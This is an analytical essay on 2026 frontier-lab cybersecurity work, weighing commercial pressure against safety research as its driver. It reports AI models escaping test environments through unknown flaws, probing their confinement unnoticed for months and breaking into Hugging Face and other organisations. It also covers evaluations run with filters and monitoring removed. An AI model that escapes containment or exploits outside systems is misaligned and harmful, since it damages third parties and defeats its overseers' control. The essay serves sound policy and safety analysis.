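# Did commercial pressure drive AI labs' risky cybersecurity work? Incentives and safety practice at frontier developers

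## What the labs did in cybersecurity and what the dispute is about

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. During 2026 several labs built models that can find software flaws and use them to break into computers. Anthropic and OpenAI sold vetted customers access to such models. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing, and in September Google confirmed that its own model had done the same.

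Critics blame commercial pressure for the labs' risky cybersecurity work. The labs reply that they cannot guard against an ability they have not measured. Other observers point to the race between labs, or to carelessness. The parties often argue about different things, because "the labs' cyber work" covers several activities and "commercial pressure drove it" can mean several things.

### Flaws, exploits and tests

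A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw to break in. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old error that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. An attacker who builds a malformed video frame can make the program write a few bytes outside its proper memory and crash. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to do much more than that with the error. But the model also wrote an exploit for a file server in the FreeBSD operating system that gives a stranger full control of the machine.

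Progress on that second step set the 2026 models apart. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), members of the same team, wrote that the model's ability to turn a flaw into a complete attack had concerned them most in internal testing.

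This kind of skill is dual-use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and often have to build an exploit to learn whether the flaw matters and whether the fix works. Attackers also need to find flaws and build exploits. Carlini and colleagues compare the new models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it breaks. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The team expects the same of the new models in the long run, but concedes that attackers could benefit first if labs release them carelessly.

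Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, learned in July how hard it is to separate the two uses. While investigating a break-in on its own servers, it gave the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder, so Hugging Face used a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

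A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, and labs usually run it before release. In cybersecurity, a common format is capture the flag, in which evaluators hide a piece of secret information on a machine in a simulated network and tell the model to break in and fetch it. The test environment is an isolated computer system meant to have no path to the outside. Evaluators also tend to switch off many of the safeguards (filters and monitoring) that stop a released model from giving harmful help. As Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the aim is to find out what the underlying model can do, and that is safe only if the environment contains the model.

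### Training, measuring and selling

A lab can make a model good at hacking, measure how good it is, and sell or publicise the result. It can have a different motive for each of these activities.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model's hacking abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, commercial pressure could have produced these abilities even if no executive wanted a hacking model or was thinking about the security market, because labs sell coding tools and so have a commercial reason to build better coding models.

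OpenAI's case is less clear. It said it had trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the model it offered to security specialists in May, mainly to refuse less, and had not intended to make it significantly more skilled. But the July break-in at Hugging Face can be traced to a training run. OpenAI (2026) first presented it as an incident during an internal evaluation. Two of its researchers gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference in August. They said models in training had been probing and then breaking out of their confines since May, for most of that time unnoticed, according to the summary in Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. In his running list, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), Willison infers that OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to teach cybersecurity skills directly.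 This is a guess, since he says he knows little about how such training works in practice. It matters because the argument that a lab must measure a danger to guard against it justifies an evaluation but does not obviously justify rewarding a model for becoming more dangerous. Willison suggests one defence, that a model may need attack skills before anyone can teach it not to use them.

Measuring is the oldest of the three and began before there was much to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and has no product of its own, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI since 2023. Anthropic started its evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and by July it had published *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), produced with an outside firm, Pattern Labs. Academics led the work on ExploitGym, the benchmark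 that OpenAI's models were trying to solve when they attacked Hugging Face.

The last step was selling, and part of what customers buy is permission to use a model for tasks it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary version of GPT‑5.5 declines, but the same model writes the exploit for a customer OpenAI has vetted.

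A lab can use the same cybersecurity test score to decide on safeguards and to advertise its model. Anthropic's product page for Claude Mythos 5.2 lists prices and compares the model's cybersecurity test scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI ended its notice about the Hugging Face incident by inviting defenders to apply for its trusted-access programme. Neither fact proves that a lab ran its tests to win customers. Because a score has both uses, the fact that a lab ran a test is little evidence of why it did so.

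### A short chronology of 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Participants would afterwards pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) fed in and $125 per million produced.
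- 7 May: OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure, above a broader tier of vetted access to GPT‑5.5.
- 2 June: Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It had also recently released Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face.
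- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, the earliest case dating from April.
- Early August: AISI reported that agents in its own tests had targeted real people and organisations. On 5 August Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed, like Anthropic's cases, to a configuration error that left the internet within reach.
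- 18 September: Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests in May. Willison notes that Google had known since July and stayed silent until *The Wall Street Journal* asked.
- 6 October: Anthropic opened a three-tier verification programme through which security teams can apply for its strongest models with fewer filters.

By September, cyber defence had become a line of business, with dedicated models, code-scanning products at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and customer vetting as part of the sale. It has kept growing since. Mythos 5.2, the current model, starts at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price, and Claude Security now runs on it. But these prices don't show how much the business earns or how that compares with the labs' other revenue. Those figures would help considerably in judging whether cyber revenue was large enough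 to influence decisions.

### What "drove" could mean

The claim that commercial pressure drove this work may be a claim about motive, that executives pursued it because they wanted revenue. The best evidence would be internal, such as budgets, emails, minutes and staff testimony. Outsiders mostly have timing and public statements, which are easy to over-read. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...*, points out that Meta's admission came one day after it launched its first coding agent. Meta was confirming a story that the news site The Information had broken, so the timing may have depended more on when reporters published than on any wish to protect the launch.

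A stronger claim is that the work would not have happened without a market. Motive doesn't settle this, since executives can want money from something they would have done anyway. The test is whether people with nothing to sell did the same work. For measuring models' hacking ability, the claim already looks weak, given AISI's record since 2023 and the universities behind ExploitGym. For selling security products, it is close to true by definition. Training is harder to judge because the answer depends on which market is missing. By Anthropic's account, hacking ability would still arrive with the next good coding model if only the demand for security products were missing. It might not arrive if there were no demand for coding models either.

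The claim can also mean that labs would have done the same work more safely had they been under less pressure to ship and sell. Evidence for this has to come from decisions in which someone chose between caution and saving time or money. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, by its own description "at the cost of research velocity". The tighter controls therefore slowed research, but that alone does not establish that anyone had earlier considered this tradeoff and chosen speed.

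AISI's testing complicates this claim, because a public body with no revenue at stake made mistakes much like those of the companies. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes deliberately giving agents open internet access, with the developers' filters off and no monitoring designed to follow the tests in real time. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI was not free of pressure, however. The labs set the pace of development, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that this pace and the soaring cost of computing power are putting pressure on evaluators.

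### Four explanations

Profit is the simplest of the four explanations. On this account, labs developed and advertised cyber capability because customers would pay for it or because it made the company look formidable. The explanation fits the labs' sale of that capability best and their early measurement of it worst.

The labs describe this work as safety research. Cheng and colleagues argue that as models become more capable, misjudging their abilities has more serious consequences, and Anthropic says it needs to know what a model can do to design suitable safeguards. If safety was the main reason, the results should have changed what the labs released and to whom. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public is the most obvious candidate for such a change, but critics interpret it very differently.

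Others blame the race between labs, in which each developer cuts caution because it expects its rivals to do so. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *'A concern to all'* (2026) said that a contest to lead a potentially lucrative industry had heightened the risk. Either pressure can exist without the other, though people often treat the race as part of the profit motive. A monopolist would still want revenue but could take its time earning it. Labs may also race for reasons that have little to do with income. Anthropic, for example, expected in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse, and it has argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A lab that believes this has reason to move fast regardless of its sales.

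Another possible explanation is poor organisation. Anthropic judged its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that, across the cases, the companies had not built a secure enough test environment. The involvement of the same contractor, Irregular, in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google supports this view, since four rivals with different products and finances are unlikely to have had exactly the same motive. In a letter on the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for US federal standards on testing and containment.

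Carelessness explains how a test environment was left unsecured, but not why companies with the money and skill to check it didn't. If they were hurrying to ship or to keep up with competitors, then commercial or competitive pressure caused the poor organisation. Poor organisation is a rival explanation only if the labs would have made the same mistakes at a slower pace.

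## The case that commercial pressure was the driver

The commercial explanation starts with the labs' need for very fast revenue growth, both to sell shares to the public and to justify the price afterwards. Companies worried about AI-assisted attacks will pay for AI-assisted defence. A lab that warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking gets the attention of those companies, as well as investors and officials. People who hold this view think the labs built and displayed hacking ability because they gained from doing both.

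Some critics think the labs built something dangerous because it would sell, while others think the labs called an ordinary improvement dangerous because that would sell. The second accusation weakens the first, since building the model was less reckless to the extent that its danger was hype. Most of the argument has been about Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from general release in April, and which accusation to take seriously depends a good deal on how capable it really was.

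### Pressure to grow

By September 2026 OpenAI's annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion and Anthropic's had reportedly passed $65 billion, according to Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*. Much of this revenue came from customers' large bills for coding agents. Dotan and colleagues saw signs that coding might not grow fast enough to carry both companies to their stock-market listings. Uber, for example, had spent its AI budget for the year within several months. Its use of agents was still growing, but by August it had cut what it paid per thousand model requests by almost 34% from the peak.

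Anthropic's plan to go public added deadlines to this pressure. The company confidentially submitted draft papers to US regulators on 1 June. *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (Bloomberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $65 billion a week earlier at a valuation of $965 billion, overtaking OpenAI for the first time. It published its prospectus in October and went public in November, and its growth slowed between the two. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic had also committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company has promised to pay for growth it has not yet achieved.

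Anthropic was not short of cash, however. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, finds that it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion left. Even in the disappointing quarter, the company grew about 45% over three months.

Shareholders also have limited means of forcing the company to act. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors may therefore choose caution at shareholders' expense, although this duty does not require them to. Investors' expectations can still influence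 directors through the share price, because a lower price makes it more expensive to raise money for computing power.

Anthropic needed to grow, but that pressure applied to everything it sold. Showing that it drove the cyber work in particular requires evidence that hacking ability was worth a lot of money.

### Cyber defence as a source of revenue

Dotan and colleagues expected cyber defence to become a major line of business for both companies, and OpenAI was trying to make it one. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, led a separate session on the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was pitching AI defence of the power grid to utilities. OpenAI has also followed GPT‑5.5‑Cyber with GPT‑6 Cyber.

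Customers had reasons to buy. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, told Dotan and colleagues that his company used the models to partly replace expensive outside security consultants. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the AI assistant start-up Town, said continuous security monitoring used to cost too much to be worthwhile but no longer did. Dotan and colleagues also cite a report in The Information that companies were moving security budgets from older software to AI tools. The Information credited the Mythos announcement with starting the scramble. That report is the best evidence that displaying a dangerous ability creates demand for defences against it, including defences that other companies sell.

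How much money this brings in is much less clear, as Dotan and colleagues acknowledge. Project Glasswing gives a rough sense of scale. Anthropic meant its $100 million in usage credits to cover participants throughout the preview, according to its page *Claude Project Glasswing*. The company's third-quarter revenue alone was 170 times that. If the credits were close to the amount of use Anthropic expected, direct sales from the programme added very little to its revenue. Claude Security and the later verified-access models may earn much more, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure for them.

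The market may also shrink. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that many of the flaws the models were finding came from older systems. Spending could rise while companies clean up old code, then fall. But companies keep writing new code, and attackers will have better models too.

On present evidence, security sales look too small to explain decisions at a company with Anthropic's revenue. Reputation is a more plausible commercial motive. A model that can find a flaw in an operating system also understands complicated software, and a bank that sees it find one may buy a lot of ordinary coding work. This fits Anthropic's own account of where the hacking ability came from. An alarming demonstration of hacking could therefore advertise the company's main product even if the company sold no security scans.

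### Announcing a model and withholding it

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first one Anthropic had published for a model it was not making commercially available. The news spread far beyond the software industry. Newport recounts in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his writing about a war to tell readers about it.

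Anthropic said it limited the release because the model was dangerous. Cheng and colleagues describe the model's skill at writing exploits as a primary motivation for giving it to defenders through Glasswing instead of releasing it to everyone. This was meant to give maintainers of important software time to repair their code before attackers had anything comparable.

Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. At least two of the partners had a direct interest in Anthropic's success. BIML's *How about that Anthropic IPO?* (2026), a post from a group that studies the security of machine learning, puts Amazon's stake at about 14.7% and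 Google's at about 13.7% at the time of the listing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. So the programme that Anthropic presented as a public good gave early access to the company's two largest corporate shareholders and ran partly through its existing sales channels.

The partner list is weak evidence of motive, even though it looks bad, because a list drawn up for safety would have looked much the same as one drawn up for sales. Anyone choosing partners purely to protect the world's software would also pick the companies that make the main operating systems, browsers and clouds. The list also included the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, and Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it added organisations from power, water and healthcare, and it estimated that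 a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

The $100 million in credits is weak evidence against commercial pressure because giving them away was a smaller sacrifice than it appears. At Anthropic's September run rate, $100 million is a little over half a day's revenue, and the credits cost the company less than their face value because it only has to supply the computing power. They also teach potential customers to use the product, as software companies' free trials have done for decades.

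A sceptic can fairly ask why Anthropic announced this so loudly when it could have recruited the partners privately and left AISI to publish the alarming results. But secrecy would have been hard to keep with about 50 organisations involved, and it would have left out every defender who wasn't invited. Anthropic later wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A company that believed this would want to warn them, though it could have done so in a way that looked less like a product launch.

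### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger?

Some of the best-known objections were about the evidence. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security researcher, said in the interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that Anthropic was persuading people of a step change that the evidence did not yet support. He thought many smaller models were just as capable. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate (how often the model reports a flaw that is not there) and no comparison with the tools security teams already use.

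Khlaaf's objection is a good one, and it became more important as the programme went on. On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. If checking is the bottleneck, the false-positive rate largely determines whether a tool saves its users work or adds to it. The age of some flaws partly addresses the comparison with existing tools. The error in FFmpeg had lasted 16 years, so whatever tools people ran on that code had missed it. But a few impressive finds don't show how well the model performs against a good conventional scanner across a whole codebase, or at what cost.

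Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued that Mythos Preview was the next step in a steady improvement. Anthropic had already said that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found over 500 exploitable, previously unknown flaws. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport called solid incremental progress. The same scores can also be read as a larger gain, because the share of tasks the model failed fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Exploit writing improved far more than that on Anthropic's Firefox test. However, Newport cites a researcher, Philo Groves, who noted that the Firefox attack worked only with certain common security features disabled. The exploits show a large gain in skill, but an attacker could not have used them unmodified against an ordinary user's browser.

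Newport's most striking evidence was that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. Stanislav Fort, an AI security specialist, tested eight existing models on the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight detected it. Newport also cited a similar result from the chief executive of Hugging Face. A reader corrected both points in a comment under the essay. The executive had been describing the same experiment, which Fort carried out with the security company Aisle. Aisle also explained in its report that the testers had given each model the faulty function directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in the first place. Aisle argues that good software around a small model can narrow the search to the relevant code, and it may be right, but the experiment did not test this.

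Outside testing supports Anthropic on the main point. AISI found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier frontier models, with the biggest gains on simulated multi-stage attacks. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. But AISI also found that the model could not reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

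Schneier may well be right that cheaper models can find many of the same flaws, since finding a flaw takes less skill than exploiting it. Reports that the model could bring down any infrastructure were overblown. But its ability to write exploits had improved sharply, and people with no commercial stake confirmed that it had improved overall. This seriously weakens the accusation of pure hype, but it does not answer the other accusation, that Anthropic built something dangerous because doing so was profitable.

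### The release in June

On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic put a model of the Mythos class on general sale under the name Claude Fable 5. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, saw this as a sign of commercial motive. His *The revenge of Claude Mythos* describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that began in 2019, when OpenAI declared its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Several people who worked on that announcement later founded Anthropic. Marcus adds that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the April announcement, and that the company judged the model safe enough to sell just as businesses were starting to limit their spending on AI.

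The timing is more awkward than Marcus suggests. Anthropic submitted its draft listing papers on 1 June. On 2 June it wrote that general access to Mythos-level capabilities would require highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse. It said it had "yet to develop" them and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had done so either. A week later it told customers that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in the safeguards.

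It is hard to believe that Anthropic solved the problem in seven days, but the product it released was not quite the one it had said it couldn't yet release safely. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, with added classifiers, which are programs that look for risky requests and answers. When a classifier finds one, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model (Quartz, 2026). In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered this. Anthropic had said in its post of 2 June that it was difficult to make safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to obstruct defenders. For Fable 5 it accepted less precise safeguards, and warned users that they would sometimes block harmless requests. Customers got the model's general intelligence but were supposed to get little of its hacking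 ability. Anthropic kept that ability for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards lifted.

The two statements can therefore both be true. But a reader of the 2 June post would hardly have guessed that a general release was days away, and Anthropic must have known by then that one was likely. A more serious problem is that Anthropic had never said in measurable terms what its safeguards would have to achieve. If it had announced in April that outside testers must fail to obtain a working exploit within a fixed number of hours, anyone could have checked in June whether it had met that standard. Without such a standard, Anthropic could decide for itself what counted as "robust enough", and it had strong commercial reasons to decide quickly.

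GPT-2, where Marcus's pattern begins, is also a weak example of it, because OpenAI eventually released the model for free. The attention may have helped OpenAI raise money, but the episode shows that researchers can announce a danger, hold a model back and then release it without having a product to sell.

Prices fell throughout this period. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 is cheaper still. If Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to charge a few rich customers for exclusive access, it soon abandoned the idea. The prices fit better with a strategy of building demand through scarcity and then selling widely, or with falling costs and improving safeguards.

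### What did holding back cost?

Anthropic's defenders answer the charge of marketing by pointing out that in April the company had the strongest model available and refused to sell it to almost everyone, even while competing with OpenAI. Companies don't usually turn down that much money for publicity, they argue.

The strength of this reply depends on how much money Anthropic could have made from a general release. Anthropic appears to have been short of computers to run its models on. In the third quarter it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing power, enough to turn its profit into a loss. If it could not have served Mythos Preview to the general public in April anyway, it gave up little revenue by withholding the model and still got credit for caution. The preview's high price is consistent with this, though a high price would also be normal for a premium product. Anthropic's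 capacity plans from the spring would settle the matter by showing whether it had set aside computers for a general launch and then cancelled the launch.

Anthropic has accepted losses outside its cybersecurity work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns investors that the conflict could lead customers to delay purchases or leave. This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic always does what is most profitable, but it is much weaker evidence about the cybersecurity work,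 where the company's principles and commercial interests favored the same choice.

The Mythos episode may have helped repair Anthropic's relations with officials. By June, Anthropic was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government while still fighting the designation. This gives some support to the claim that warnings of danger attract officials, but if the warnings are correct, governments also have good reason to work with a company that controls a powerful cyber capability.

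### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus offers a test of the claim that talk of danger attracts investors. Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors, so if the claim is true, it should contain plenty of such talk.

Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic says that people could misuse its models to create malware, send fraudulent messages and attack infrastructure, and that criminals have already used AI to discover vulnerabilities and evade detection in high-profile attacks. It worries that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems, since its models now write a growing share of its code. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic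 incident.

These warnings are poor evidence of salesmanship. A company about to sell shares has a strong legal incentive to list everything that might go wrong, because investors can sue over risks it failed to disclose. Unlike the headlines, Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety closely, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and had tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could.

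If that is right, Anthropic's advisers seem to have thought investors wanted reassurance more than drama. Nothing in the prospectus suggests that Anthropic expected people to buy the shares because the technology was frightening, though fear may still sell security products and an impressive demonstration may still raise a company's valuation. The prospectus does suggest that a public listing can discourage a company from saying how much profit it would give up to be safe, which is a different commercial pressure from the one most critics have in mind.

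### From profit to motive

Most of the evidence so far shows that the labs benefited from their cyber work. It does not show that they did the work for that benefit, and inferring motive from benefit is often wrong. Surgeons earn money from operations, and some perform unnecessary ones for that reason, but a surgeon's income does not show that a particular patient did not need surgery. Showing that requires finding operations that only the money can explain.

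A fact supports the profit explanation only to the extent that it would be surprising if the lab had been acting for safety. The choice of Glasswing partners doesn't support it, because we would expect the same choice under either motive. Nor does the existence of a price, because even a cautious lab has to pay for computers. The publicity in April slightly favours the profit explanation. The sudden change of tone between 2 and 9 June is stronger evidence, because a lab concerned only with safety would have had no reason to hurry and some reason to explain what had changed. The filters on Fable 5 are evidence against the profit explanation, because they annoyed paying customers, and a lab that cared only about sales would have made them as light as it could get away with.

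Withholding a model can be both sincere and profitable. Anthropic openly presents its stock-market listing as a step towards mitigating the risks of AI, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). An executive who believes this can pursue revenue with a clear conscience. We learn little by asking whether such an executive is sincere, because sincere and cynical executives make the same choice when safety is profitable. Their choices differ only when it isn't, for example when a model fails a test shortly before an important launch. Records of such occasions, including launches that a lab delayed and the reasons people gave at the time, would be better evidence than public statements.

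Suspicions of hidden motives went further after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face*, the analyst Esteban Kolsky called the account too convenient and said the models had been given the ability to escape for public relations. A contributor to an online discussion suggested more cautiously that OpenAI might have left its test environment somewhat permissive because dramatic behaviour would show off its models, but said there was no evidence of this. Kolsky also offers no evidence, only the belief that a model could not have learned to escape unless someone intended it to. That belief is mistaken, because a model trained to find and exploit flaws can use that skill on the computer it is running on. In the same article, Kolsky's colleague Holger Mueller saw serious mistakes in configuration and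 oversight.

Better evidence supports a less sinister link between the Mythos publicity and that break-in. In a later essay, Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had adopted increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic, whose reputation in cybersecurity had soared after Mythos. OpenAI had reportedly been warned that this could lead to a hacking incident. If the report is accurate, Anthropic's display of hacking ability made OpenAI value that ability enough to take risks for it, without anyone at OpenAI needing to want an incident.

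Dotan and colleagues imagine tense conversations inside both companies between people who care most about safety and people who care most about money, and remark that cybersecurity is something they can agree on. A project that both groups support gets staff and computers quickly, and nobody has much reason to argue for slowing it down. The most accurate version of the commercial case may therefore be that profit made the work larger and faster without being anyone's main reason for starting it. If so, commercial pressure should show most clearly in the parts of the work that the two groups value differently, such as patching. Repairing volunteers' software protects many people but brings in very little money. Anthropic said in June that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Its spending on fixes, compared with its spending on the products it sells, will be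 a fairer test of its priorities than the Mythos announcement was.

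## The case that the work served safety research

The labs say they measured models' hacking ability so they could guard against it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI describes cybersecurity evaluations as a routine step before release. Staff find out what a model can do, then decide what safeguards the public version needs. A model that can only crash a program needs few safeguards, while one that can take over a server needs filters that withstand determined attempts to bypass them.

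Safety research is a much better explanation for why labs switched off safeguards to run the tests than for why they trained models with such abilities at all.

### Why testers reduce refusals

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as a model that can't do it. If a lab mistakes refusal for inability, it will underestimate what an attacker could achieve by bypassing the refusals. Evaluators call this error under-elicitation, and they reduce refusals to avoid it.

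*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing a model only with its safety filters on can understate its capabilities. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 on 898 tasks that involved turning a known flaw into a working exploit. The model succeeded 120 times with OpenAI's filters off and never with the default filters on. The filters stopped 88.2% of the attempts before the model had used any tools, and the remaining attempts got no further than looking around.

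A lab needs both numbers because the 120 successes show how much ability the filters must contain, and the zero shows that they contained it when the model received ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues did not report how well the filters work against someone trying to trick them, which is the case that should worry a lab most.

How long a model keeps working on a task also affects its score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, partly because the newer model often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. Claude Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits when Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six. Evaluators looking for the upper limit of a model's ability therefore give it plenty of time and discourage it from stopping early, which makes the measurement accurate but the test more dangerous. OpenAI allowed some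 agents far more reasoning than its public products do, and later found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe the test environment.

Labs differ in how many safeguards they remove for evaluations. Anthropic ran the evaluations involved in its own incidents without the filters and monitoring it uses for released models, but the models kept their safety training. It sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack this training, but did not use them in those evaluations.

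The need to measure a model's ability justifies removing whatever stops it from trying, but not removing monitoring, because a system that watches the model and alerts staff doesn't change its score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring models' written reasoning on many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it puts around ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. If those instructions don't change the model's legitimate score, evaluators can measure its ability at much lower risk.

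### Beth Barnes's argument

Beth Barnes of METR, which evaluates frontier models, thinks OpenAI deserves credit for running such tests. Her comments appear in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a survey of reactions to the break-in on the blog Astral Codex Ten. She calls knowledge of dangerous capabilities a public good. Governments, defenders and rival labs benefit from learning what the best models can do, even if they didn't help pay for the test. Companies tend to produce too little of such goods because they can't charge everyone who benefits.

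The company running the test takes on the trouble and the risk that a model with few refusals does something bad. OpenAI could have avoided both by testing a model that refused most requests, ignoring the possibility of under-elicitation and reporting no worrying ability. A company that cared only about profit would be tempted to do that, so Barnes counts OpenAI's decision to run the harder test in its favour. She is not a complete outsider, because METR investigated the break-in with OpenAI's cooperation, but her reasoning does not depend on trusting her.

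Barnes's argument depends on high scores being unwelcome. They are unwelcome for an ability that no respectable customer wants, such as helping to make a biological weapon. But defenders pay for hacking ability, and by the summer of 2026 a high score with the filters off showed them what they would be buying. Commercial labs then had their own reasons to run the test and run it well. The argument is therefore stronger for the early evaluations, when labs had little to sell, than for those that followed the launch of Mythos Preview.

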